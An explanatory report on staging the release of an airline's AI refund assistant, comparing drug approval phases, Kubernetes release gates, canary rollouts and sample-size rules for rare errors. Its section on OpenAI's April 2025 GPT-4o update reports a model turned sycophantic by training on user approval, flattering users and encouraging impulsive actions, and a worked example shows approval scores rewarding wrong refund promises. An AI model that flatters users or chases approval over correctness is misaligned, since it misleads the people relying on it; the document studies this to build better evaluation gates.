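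Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, traced 167 uses of cancer drugs that received this provisional approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61% had gained full approval, 19% had been withdrawn by companies or the FDA, and 20% remained unresolved. Of the 31 withdrawn uses, 12 had shown no benefit, 10 had raised concerns about safety or efficacy, and 9 never received confirmatory data. Withdrawal typically took 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 7.3 years if it was not. That comparison is based on only 31 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

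Full approval is also weaker proof of a drug's benefit than it sounds. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs that were first approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth, and were later converted to full approval. A third of them had still not been shown to help patients live longer or better.

Congress tightened the rules in 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report progress every 180 days, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since, although the FDA had begun its effort to remove such uses before the law passed. Manufacturers have contested only three withdrawals. Two took 11 and 30 months under the old procedure, and the third took seven months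 under the new one.

Confirmatory trials still run late. In 2022 government inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that had missed their original dates. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late and one nearly five years late. Because one count is of drugs and the other is of requirements, the lower number doesn't show that the problem has shrunk by a third. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that the most beneficial cancer drugs tend to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, and recommends treating delay as a warning sign.

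If the airline adopts a provisional status, it should therefore start the confirming test before granting the status. Drug companies find it harder to recruit for a trial once patients can get the drug without joining one. The airline would have a similar difficulty after promotion, because it will have reassigned the human agents it needs for comparison. It should also set the passing score beforehand and stick to it. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, based on levels of a protein that reached less than 1% of normal. Key staff had thought 10% was the minimum that would predict a benefit. The manufacturer missed its deadline for confirming that the drug works but still sells it.

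An accelerated approval from the FDA continues until somebody ends it, so a company that is late with its confirming trial benefits from the delay. The airline can improve on this by giving the assistant's provisional status an expiry date, after which the assistant goes back to being experimental unless it has passed the confirming test.

### From drug phases to AI stages

In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020), Park, Jackson and colleagues made an early proposal to apply the drug-trial phases to AI. They all worked for IBM and were writing about software that advises doctors. In phase 0, developers find out what users need, check the data and measure accuracy on stored cases. Phase 1 is for adjusting the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and for testing whether users understand the output. In phase 2, the intended users try the tool under controlled conditions.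 Phase 3 is a large trial against standard care, ideally randomised, and phase 4 is monitoring for drift and unexpected harm after deployment.

This is a proposal, with no evidence that tools which pass through the phases turn out better. Its most useful idea is that an AI tool works through the person who reads it. A pill has much the same chemistry whoever takes it, but correct advice can still do harm if the reader misunderstands it or trusts it too much. Park and colleagues conclude that a trial should compare people working with the tool to people working without it, rather than comparing the tool to people. They also want someone other than the developers to run the later phases.

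The sequence for the refund assistant follows that of drug trials but adds a shadow run, in which the assistant answers live questions but nobody sees or acts on its answers. Drug trials have no equivalent, because a drug affects any patient who takes it.

| Stage | What the airline does | Question to answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on past cases | Puts questions from closed claims to the assistant | Does it apply the fare rules correctly? | How it copes with new questions |
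| Shadow run | Has the assistant draft answers to live questions while agents reply without seeing them | Does it cope with today's passengers and bookings? | What passengers do with its answers |
| Small supervised use | Lets it answer 400 conversations a week, with an agent approving each reply | Do passengers understand it, and what goes wrong? | How it performs without the agent |
| Controlled comparison | Assigns passengers at random to the assistant or to the existing service | Do passengers get the right refund at least as often? | Rare errors and later changes |
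| Wide use with surveillance | Opens it to all 20,000 conversations a week | Does it go on working? | What would have happened without it |

### The refund assistant, stage by stage

The airline's files on past cases record what its agents decided, and agents make mistakes, so an assistant that disagrees with a file may be right. Two people who know the fare conditions should therefore decide each test case without seeing the agent's decision. Comparing their answers with the files also shows how often the agents were right, which the airline will need to know later.

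The shadow run replaces old questions with current ones, but it fairly tests only the assistant's first reply. After the first exchange, the passenger is responding to the human agent, so the rest of the conversation is not the one she would have had with the assistant. If passengers usually need three or four exchanges to explain themselves, the shadow run will miss errors that build up over a conversation, such as forgetting that a passenger booked two tickets.

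Small supervised use is the first stage in which passengers read the assistant's words. At 400 conversations a week, an assistant at the airline's limit of 0.5% would make about two serious errors a week. The agents should catch these, but they may miss some, because people who approve draft after draft, 94% of them correct, soon stop reading closely. The airline can measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue, with a second check to keep them from passengers, and counting how many the agents approve. If they approve a third of them, having an agent read every reply is a much weaker safeguard than it seems.

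In the controlled comparison, the airline should assign whole bookings at random, so that a couple on the same booking don't get different treatment and discuss it. Weeks later, staff who don't know which service handled a claim should check a sample from each group to see whether passengers got what they were owed. Complaints aren't an adequate measure, because people who never learn of an error don't complain about it. The assistant's group should include the passengers it passes to human agents, because the airline is deciding whether to adopt the assistant and those handoffs together.

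Matching the existing service is not enough. The FDA warns that a trial may find a new drug no worse than an old one because neither works. If the agents make serious errors in 2% of conversations, an assistant that matches them has a serious error rate four times the airline's limit of 0.5%. The assistant has to do no worse than the agents and also keep its rate below 0.5%.

Passengers don't see the assistant in the first two stages, and it should carry an experimental label in the next two. The evidence for stable status is as complete as it will ever be when the comparison ends. An airline in a hurry could grant provisional status after supervised use, if the comparison is already running and the page shows when that status expires.

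### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider whether governments should license "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as the FDA licenses drugs. They say the FDA is distinctive because it requires companies to test their products and uses the results to decide whether those products may go on sale. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI often fails to meet. Some of their objections apply less strongly to a refund assistant, which is much smaller in scale than the systems they discuss.

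One objection is that the product is hard to define, because an AI application can change between stages. A drug regulator approves a molecule that stays the same from phase 1 to phase 3, and separate rules govern later changes to an approved drug. If engineers rewrite an AI assistant's instructions after the shadow run, the shadow run tested a different assistant. Park and colleagues admit that a system that keeps learning may have to repeat several phases at once. The airline's status record solves much of this problem, provided that somebody decides after each edit which stages to repeat. The contrast with drugs is also not absolute, since an antibiotic can stop working when the bacteria change, even though its molecule stays the same.

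Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that anyone can measure the risks of frontier AI. Drug regulators know where to look for most harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have well-tested ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone estimate how likely each failure is. This objection is strong against licensing a general-purpose model but fairly weak against testing a refund assistant, because the airline can name most of the serious errors in advance, such as a wrong refusal, promise or deadline. It cannot name them all, since passengers may type anything.

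Harm also spreads differently with AI than with drugs. A drug mainly harms the person who takes it, and one patient's bad reaction doesn't usually cause another's, though there are exceptions such as infectious diseases. Carpenter and Ezell worry that harms from AI may pass from one person or system to the next. For the airline, the bigger problem is that errors come in batches. Suppose 3% of conversations concern bereavement fares, and someone deletes the page about them from the documents. The assistant could then give 600 passengers the same wrong answer within a week, which is six times its limit for errors of all kinds. A trial that ended the week before would not have detected this problem.

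Responsibility for an AI application is also spread out, because several companies may share control of it, whereas a drug has one sponsor that answers to the FDA. The airline cannot put its model provider through a trial.

The airline most clearly fails the condition that outsiders can see the testing. A company must register its drug with the FDA before testing it on people, so it can hardly run five trials and report only one. Nobody outside the airline will know how many times it ran the comparison. If a worthless assistant has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck each time, it has a 12% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An easy remedy is to write down the plan, including the number of attempts, and send a dated copy to someone outside the team.

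Supporters of an FDA for AI also have a serious argument. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told a congressional hearing in 2023 that an agency like the FDA should weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale deployment. Carpenter and Ezell themselves give the best reason for this. A company usually needs less evidence to satisfy itself than a regulator would demand, so the regulator's power to reject a product makes the company test more. The company also has reason to be honest about this product because it will want approval for the next one. Opponents would rely on self-regulation, or on lawsuits after the harm. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval often exists alongside other kinds of regulation, and they think better test methods could remove some of the obstacles. They take no position on whether the benefits of drug approval itself outweigh its drawbacks.

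As in drug approval, the airline can separate the people who build the application from the person who decides whether it counts as stable. It could let its head of customer relations refuse promotion. That is a weaker check than a regulator, since the head of customer relations and the engineers have the same boss, but it is much better than letting the engineers promote their own work.

### The cost of waiting

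Every stage delays something that may do good, and for cancer drugs the loss can be very large. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2022 accelerated approval had added about 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients, an average of about three and a half months each. Requiring every company to wait for final proof would have lost much of that gain.

The same reasoning applies to the airline on a smaller scale. Suppose its agents make serious errors in 0.8% of conversations and the assistant would make them in 0.4%. Each week of delay then means that about 80 more passengers encounter a serious error. If the assistant's true rate is 1.2%, about as many more do for each week that the airline launches too early. The airline runs the stages to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

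But delay harms the airline less than it harms patients waiting for a drug. Most people can't get a drug before the FDA approves it, which is why patients with HIV pressed for a faster route. Passengers can use an experimental assistant from the third stage onwards. While the assistant isn't labeled "stable", the airline mostly loses staff time and the business of passengers put off by the warning. Those losses are real, but they are a poor reason to skip the comparison.

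The more worrying risk of delay is that the airline's evidence will expire. A phase 3 drug trial can take four years because the molecule will still exist at the end, but a short-lived rented model could be retired before twelve weeks of stages are finished. The airline should check the model's retirement date before it begins and run stages at the same time where it safely can. For instance, the shadow run can start while staff are still marking the past cases, because passengers won't see the results of either.

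## Setting release gates: lessons from software

Software engineers rely less on proof before release than drug companies do, because they can often withdraw a bad version within hours, while nobody can take back a pill that someone has swallowed. They release a new version to a few people, watch what happens and make sure they can withdraw it. A release gate is a condition that a version must meet before it reaches the next group of users. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers, publishes its gates and the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can study them.

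### From alpha to general availability

Kubernetes puts most new features behind a switch, and the feature's stage determines the switch's setting. The table follows the project's deprecation policy, where Kubernetes also states how long it will keep each kind of interface.

| Stage | Switch | What users can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Off, unless an administrator turns it on | The project may remove the feature without notice |
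| Beta | Usually on, but administrators can turn it off | An interface normally has nine months before the project marks it for removal, and nine more before it stops working |
| General availability (stable) | Permanently on | An interface stays for as long as the current major version of Kubernetes |

A release candidate is a nearly final build of a whole release, not a stage for a single feature. Kubernetes publishes about three releases a year. From about the twelfth week of each cycle, it accepts only critical bug fixes, and the most urgent bugs delay the release until they are fixed.

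In alpha, the airline's own staff would use the refund assistant. In beta, passengers would use it and see a notice that it is experimental. The release candidate would be the exact version the airline expects to promote to stable status, which would correspond to general availability.

### No significant change at promotion

Kubernetes' *KEP-5241* (2025) tightened the project's rules for features that administrators can switch on or off. Developers must now finish a feature's functions, tests, security and monitoring before beta, because beta usually turns the feature on in working systems around the world. The feature must then get real use, while administrators can still switch it off, before it becomes generally available. Developers must also resolve every problem that beta users find, and the move to general availability must not significantly change the feature.

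The last condition matters most for an AI application, because the evidence from beta has to be about the version the public will get. Suppose version 14 of the refund assistant handles 10,000 conversations in beta and makes 40 serious errors, a rate of 0.4%. Twenty-five of them concern bereavement fares, so on promotion day an engineer adds a paragraph about those fares to the instructions, creating version 15. If the paragraph fixes those errors and changes nothing else, the rate drops to 0.15%. But it might also make the assistant too generous to anyone who mentions an illness. The airline can't know version 15's error rate from the beta, because passengers used only version 14.

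The airline should find and fix problems during beta, then run the repaired version unchanged for a final period. Each further fix restarts that period, so a team that corrects every clumsy sentence will never finish. The Kubernetes freeze suggests a sensible compromise of fixing the serious errors and saving the rest for the next version. Some passengers will then see flaws that the airline already knows about, but that seems acceptable in exchange for knowing the error rate.

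Kubernetes leaves its reviewers to judge which changes are significant. A reviewer can often trace what a small edit to ordinary code will affect, but nobody can reliably do this for an edit to a sentence in a language model's instructions. The airline should therefore compare the hashes in its status record and treat any difference as significant until someone has decided what new evidence the change requires.

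When developers want to add to a feature that is already in beta, the Kubernetes project tells them to give the addition its own switch and take it through the stages separately. The airline could do the same if it wants the assistant to issue refunds as well as explain them. The explanations could be stable while the refund tool is still experimental, and a fault in the tool would not force the airline to withdraw both.

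### Canary releases and waiting periods

A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users and compares its results with the old version's before releasing it more widely. In an example from Google's chapter *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

This dilution protects users, but it can also hide the fault. Suppose the current refund assistant makes serious errors in 0.4% of conversations, a new version makes them in 2%, and the airline gives the new version 5% of the traffic. The overall rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.4% = 0.48%, which is below the airline's limit of 0.5%. A manager who watched only the overall rate would let the rollout continue, so the airline has to report each version's errors separately.

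The airline should also run the two versions at the same time. Google warns against comparing results before and after a switch, because many other things change over time. A storm that cancels 300 flights, for example, would bring harder questions and could make whichever version was running then look worse. Both versions could also go wrong together, for instance by reading the same faulty fare document, so the airline has to apply its 0.5% limit as well as compare them.

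Some faults take time to appear, so engineers build waiting periods, called bake time, into their releases. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, described its practice in comments to a US standards agency (AWS, 2021). A new version typically starts with at most 10% of the requests in one location, and the release system waits at least an hour before going further. It waits at least 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group of regions, so a typical change takes four or five business days to reach everyone. The system can also require a minimum number of requests, such as 100, before it continues, in case an hour passes with little traffic.

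Those waits would be far too short for the refund assistant, because ten percent of its traffic is about 12 conversations an hour. Even after 100 conversations, a version with a serious error rate of 2% would have a 13% chance of having made no serious errors. The wait should therefore last until staff have checked enough conversations against the bookings.

*Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on the navigation app's services. By that estimate, the other three-quarters need some other defence.

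### Switches and rollback

Feature switches are useful outside Kubernetes too. AWS points out that a company can install software with a new feature turned off, turn the feature on later and, if it causes trouble, turn it off again without reinstalling the old version. The airline could put bereavement questions behind a switch. If the assistant started mishandling them, staff could send those passengers to human agents within minutes and leave everything else running.

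But a switch that works instantly can also do damage instantly. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two big failures in late 2025. The first, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Both times, Cloudflare had just sent a configuration change to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. New software went first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic reversal if something looked wrong, but configuration changes skipped these steps. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases most of its internal configuration changes gradually too.

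The refund assistant's instructions are configuration in this sense, because anyone with access can change them in seconds. An airline that spent six weeks testing a new model and then let the marketing department edit the instructions on a Friday afternoon would repeat Cloudflare's mistake. AWS releases configuration changes in stages, as it does code, and many of its teams avoid releasing anything on Fridays.

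Rollback returns users to the previous version, and it works only if engineers have prepared for it. The most common obstacle at AWS is a new version that stores or sends data in a format the old one cannot read. The airline would have this problem if version 15 saved unfinished claims in a format that version 14 couldn't open. AWS engineers avoid it by first releasing a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. A few days later, they release a version that writes the new format. They also test the rollback by installing the new version on about half the test machines, then on all of them, and then going back to the old version.

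Rolling back is harder for the airline than it is for AWS with its own code. The provider may already have retired the old model, leaving nothing to go back to. At the first promotion there is no earlier stable version either, so rolling back means sending passengers to human agents. If a conversation takes an agent ten minutes, 20,000 conversations a week would need about 90 full-time staff. An airline that reassigned those people as soon as it promoted the application could no longer roll back. It should reassign them in stages, as confidence grows, and have a simple claim form ready for passengers the remaining agents can't serve.

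Rollback also does not help passengers who have already received a wrong answer. The airline needs to log which version handled each conversation so that it can write to the people affected.

### Permanent beta

A project can avoid most of these gates by never promoting anything, and Kubernetes developers have been strongly tempted to do this. Ingress, which directs outside traffic to the right program, reached beta in 2015 and was still there in 2020. Kubernetes' *Moving Forward From Beta* attributes this to weak incentives. Companies that want a feature help get it to beta, because it is then on by default, but once they have what they wanted, they have less reason to finish the work.

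Kubernetes' *KEP-1635* (2019) tries to prevent permanent betas by giving each beta version of an interface nine months to become stable or be replaced by a new beta. Either way, the project removes the old beta after 18 months. This forces developers to keep working, but a team could still stay in beta forever by issuing a new version every nine months.

The beta label also did little to stop people from relying on unfinished work. Kubernetes' documentation advised against using beta interfaces in production, but a survey cited in its *KEP-3136* found that over 90% of administrators had left them on there. The project responded by turning new beta interfaces off by default. KubeVirt, a related project for running virtual machines, recently began turning beta features on by default because those that started off got too little testing in real use. The right default depends on who a failure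 would harm. A KubeVirt administrator can read the release notes and turn a feature off, but a passenger who wants a refund probably doesn't know the setting exists.

Gmail is the best-known consumer product to have stayed in beta for years. Google launched it in April 2004, and five years later it had more than 100 million users, according to Slate (2009). It left beta in July 2009. *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature* (Coleman, 2009) lists the milestones at which people had expected Gmail to leave beta, such as open sign-ups, a mobile app and support for 53 languages.

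Google's staff gave different reasons for the delay. In a statement quoted in Northwestern University's *Google Apps no longer in Beta* (2009), Dave Armstrong, a marketing head in Google's business division, said the label showed that Google was constantly improving its products and did not mean they were unready for businesses. He added that each team had set criteria for leaving beta and that the products now met them, which is hard to reconcile with the products having been ready all along. The Next Web quoted Matt Glotzbach, a product director, as saying that Google had no consistent policies or definitions for beta.

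Armstrong's view has some merit. Gmail did keep changing, as its label indicated, and the label doesn't seem to have deprived users of support. In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Google Apps Exit Beta. Seriously!*, Google said that its business suite, which included Gmail, had offered a service agreement and round-the-clock support since its launch two years earlier, and that more than 1.75 million companies were using it.

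Those same facts are the case against the label, because if 1.75 million companies can depend on a beta product under contract, nobody can tell from the word "beta" whether to depend on it. The argument for permanent beta is somewhat stronger for an AI application, whose model may change every few months. But once the refund assistant answers 20,000 passengers a week and the airline has reassigned the human agents, passengers depend on it even if it is still labeled experimental. A permanent notice would then mainly give the airline an excuse not to collect the evidence. An experimental notice is reasonable while passengers can easily choose a human agent and the airline has set a date for deciding whether the assistant is stable.

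### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of release gates at an AI company happened at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

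OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed the use of memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

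The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. The new version's results on stored test questions, including those about behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users rather than sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different users at the same time, the small group who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

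OpenAI therefore had to choose between acting on good metrics and acting on a few people's unease. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this a mistake. Staff watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

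OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future, with their known limitations.

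A slower rollout might not have prevented the problem with OpenAI's update. AWS takes four or five business days to roll out an ordinary code change, and OpenAI reached everyone in about two, but OpenAI had already A/B tested the update on a small group, with favourable results. Waiting longer would have helped only if someone had been reading the conversations or measuring something the A/B test did not.

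### User approval as a gate

Another weakness of OpenAI's A/B tests was that they measured, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval even if its answers have not improved.

The refund assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 passengers are entitled to a refund, and that 90% of those who hear "yes" approve of the answer, compared with 30% of those who hear "no". If the assistant is always right, 540 + 120 = 660 passengers approve. If a new version also says yes to 100 passengers who aren't entitled to a refund, approval rises to 630 + 90 = 720. An A/B test judged on approval would clearly favor the new version, even though one in ten of its conversations contains a serious error.

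Approval is still worth measuring, because a sharp fall may mean that the assistant has become rude or confusing. The airline should investigate such a fall, but it should not let a rise in approval make up for errors or settle a doubt that a tester has raised.

Deciding how much power to give testers is harder. They were right about GPT-4o, but that is one case, and it became famous because the launch went wrong. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, letting any unease block a launch would stop nearly everything. A better rule would be to pause the launch until someone has turned the doubt into a test. If a tester thinks the assistant has become too agreeable, for example, a colleague could take a day or two to write 50 conversations in which a passenger with no claim pleads, flatters or threatens, and count how often the assistant gives in.

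### Where software gates fall short

The alarms that trigger automatic rollbacks at AWS track problems such as failed requests, slow replies and overloaded processors. In its canary example, Google lists correctness as a possible metric but prefers error codes and response times because they clearly indicate problems. Both choices make sense for a service that looks up product prices. But if the refund assistant tells a passenger in two seconds that her refundable ticket is non-refundable, the request has succeeded and none of these alarms will go off.

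Interface tests can also miss a drop in accuracy. The airline's website might require each reply to contain a ticket number, a yes or no, and an explanation. A test can confirm that all three are there and that the assistant rejects an invalid ticket number. The assistant could pass every time while its share of correct answers fell from 94% to 80%.

Software engineers also expect a test to give the same result whenever the code is the same, and they call it "flaky" if it doesn't. Kubernetes requires a feature's tests to go at least two weeks without flakiness before the feature becomes stable. A language model's answers vary, so the airline cannot apply that rule and has to set a maximum error rate instead. It also needs an alarm based on answers that people have checked, which will be slower and more expensive than counting error codes.

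### A promotion checklist for the refund assistant

Kubernetes used to let a feature's developers set their own conditions for promotion. *KEP-1194* (2019) explains that this often left out the point of view of the people who would have to run the feature, so the project created a separate team of reviewers and an automatic check that stops any promotion without their approval. The airline can likewise divide the power to block promotion among people who did not build the assistant.

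| Condition | Evidence | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| The version is the one tested | Hashes match those from the final beta period | An engineer from another team |
| Serious errors are rare | Checked conversations support a rate below 0.5% for this version alone | Head of customer relations |
| Beta faults are closed | No serious fault remains open, or the task now goes to human agents | Manager responsible for fare rules |
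| The assistant withstands pressure | It keeps to correct refusals when testers plead or threaten | Any tester, until a test settles the doubt |
| Gradual opening has gone well | Each step lasted its full waiting period without an alarm | Operations manager |
| Rollback works | Staff have rehearsed it, and enough agents are available | Contact-centre manager |
| Someone will notice bad answers | Staff check a sample every day and can stop the assistant | Contact-centre manager |
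| The public notice is accurate | It gives the permitted tasks and known limitations | The airline's consumer lawyer |

Each of these people needs a deputy and a deadline. Kubernetes has required its reviewers' approval since version 1.21. The reviewers told developers that they were a small team with limited time, and Kubernetes asked for paperwork a week early to help them. KEP-1194 treats a delay as appropriate when developers need it to improve the feature, but as harmful when the reviewers are simply too busy. The airline should not count a busy reviewer's silence as consent, because releases would then go through without review in the busiest weeks.

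Someone senior will occasionally want to overrule a decision to block a release. The airline could reserve that power for its chief operating officer, who would have to give written reasons before the release and attach the original objection.

Urgent fixes need a faster release process. AWS lets teams shorten the waiting periods for changes such as security fixes, but only if its most senior engineers review the change. The team also keeps the change as small as possible and monitors its release. Switching the assistant off should need no approval. If it starts promising refunds to everyone overnight, the duty manager should be able to stop it alone.

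## How many cases and how much time are enough

Suppose the airline's staff check 100 of the refund assistant's conversations and find no serious errors. The promotion checklist requires evidence of a serious error rate below 0.5%, and 100 conversations are too few to provide it. An assistant with a rate of exactly 0.5% would make no serious errors in 100 conversations about 61% of the time.

### The rule of three

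Let *p* be the true rate of serious errors, and suppose staff pick *n* conversations at random and check them all. Each conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The airline wants *n* to be large enough that an assistant at the limit would rarely produce a clean record. If "rarely" means 5% of the time, then

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 0.5% requires 3/0.005 = 600 cases, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000. Conversely, after *n* clean cases, the airline can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

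If reviewers find errors, the airline needs a larger sample. To allow for *k* errors, it replaces the left side of the equation with the probability of seeing *k* or fewer. The table gives the results for the 0.5% limit and the chance that assistants of different quality would pass.

| Cases reviewed | Serious errors allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.4% | Passes if 0.2% | Passes if 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
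| 600 | 0 | 9% | 30% | 55% |
| 950 | 1 | 11% | 43% | 75% |
| 1,260 | 2 | 12% | 54% | 87% |

The smallest test costs the least, but an assistant with one-fifth of the allowed error rate would still fail it 45% of the time, so an airline that trusts its product should pay for the larger sample. An assistant only slightly better than the limit will usually fail all three tests. Even with 40 serious errors in 10,000 checked conversations, a rate of 0.4%, the upper confidence bound would be 0.52%, which is still above the limit.

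A looser standard needs far fewer cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on simulated robots, calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The number of runs needed rises to 77 if there is one failure and 105 if there are two.

The airline has to choose its row before the review starts. If it plans for 600 cases but extends the review to 950 after finding one error and to 1,260 after finding a second, an assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit will pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

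These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they miss one in five, they will find errors in only 0.4% of conversations with an assistant at the limit, and the number of cases needed rises from 600 to 750.

### When updates outrun the evidence

The airline can complete 200 reviews a week. The count restarts with each new version, so the time between updates limits what the airline can show about any one version.

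| New version every | Reviews per version | Upper limit with no serious errors | Upper limit with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 200 | 1.49% | 2.35% |
| 2 weeks | 400 | 0.75% | 1.18% |
| 4 weeks | 800 | 0.37% | 0.59% |
| 13 weeks | 2,600 | 0.12% | 0.18% |

If the airline updates the assistant every week, it can never collect enough reviews to show that a version meets the 0.5% limit, however good the assistant is. If it releases a new version every four weeks, it can collect the 600 clean reviews it needs by the end of the third week, which leaves one week before the next version replaces the current one. A single serious error raises the requirement to 950 reviews, which would take more than four weeks to collect.

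Updating less often is the simplest remedy. It depends on little else, such as the provider's model or the fare rules, changing while the airline waits. Passengers also face known faults for longer.

The airline could also review more conversations. At ten minutes each, 200 reviews take about 33 hours, or roughly one person's week, and 600 would take three people. That is a small team compared with the 90 or so human agents needed to answer every conversation, and it would let the airline update every week. The extra reviewers have to be as careful as the first one, and they should do as much of the work as possible before release, in a shadow run or a supervised trial. Otherwise the airline will still finish gathering evidence on a version just as it is replaced.

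The remedy that takes the least work is to carry over evidence from earlier versions at reduced weight. If each old case counts as a fraction *d* of a new one, then with d = 0.5, 200 clean reviews of the new version and 800 of the old one count as 600. This assumes that the new version behaves much like the old one, which an update puts in doubt. Suppose an update breaks the answers about bereavement fares, which come up in 3% of conversations, and the assistant now gets a quarter of them seriously wrong. This fault alone causes serious errors in 0.75% of conversations. The chance that none of these errors would appear in the sample is 22% with 200 new reviews and 1% with 600. The old reviews can't reveal the fault, because staff did them before the update introduced it.

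There is no formula for the right discount. It might reasonably be close to 1 for a corrected spelling mistake and should be 0 for a new model. The airline should first pay for more reviewers and use the discount only for small edits, preferably after running both versions on the same cases to see which answers got worse.

### Which cases count

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The test score then estimates performance on that population, with a margin of error. For a score *s* on *n* questions marked right or wrong, the 95% margin is 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n). If the assistant's 94% accuracy came from 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 1.5 points.

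That formula doesn't work when errors are rare. With no errors in 600 cases, it gives a margin of zero, as if the assistant never made errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually much too narrow for small tests, and recommends other methods below a few hundred cases. The rule of three avoids the problem because it uses the exact probability of a sample with no errors.

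All of these methods need cases that resemble real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, says that a test result generalises only if the test has enough cases, the cases resemble those in actual use, and a pass reflects a general ability rather than familiarity with the test. Six hundred questions written by the airline's engineers would be enough, but they probably wouldn't resemble real use, since engineers write clearer questions than stranded passengers do.

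Even a random sample may contain few examples of an important group. Of 600 random conversations, about 18 would concern bereavement fares. If all 18 had no serious errors, the assistant could still be making serious errors in up to 15% of such conversations. The airline can deliberately review more bereavement-fare conversations, as long as it gives them their true 3% weight when it calculates the overall rate.

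Time matters for the same reason. The assistant handles 600 conversations in about five hours, but those hours may not include a strike, a new timetable or the Christmas rush. No formula gives the right number of weeks. The sample should cover the conditions the airline expects while the version is in use, and the status record should list any it missed.

Real use also involves far more cases than any test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that this difference in scale can cause testing to miss failures even if the test questions are perfectly realistic. If we consider every error rate equally likely before the review begins, then after *n* clean cases, the probability that the next *m* cases will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 600 clean reviews, the next 600 conversations have an even chance of all being clean, but a full week of 20,000 has only about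 a 3% chance. An application promoted on the basis of 600 clean cases may therefore still make some serious errors every week.

Related cases count for less than independent ones. Several questions about one passage, or several rewordings of one fare problem, tend to go right or wrong together. Allowing for this made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large in Miller's analysis. The usual correction divides the number of cases by

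1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of cases from each source and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem had its own template and by 9.2 points when the problems shared ten templates. *ρ* was 0.74 for the mathematics problems and 0.037 for software tasks from the same code repository.

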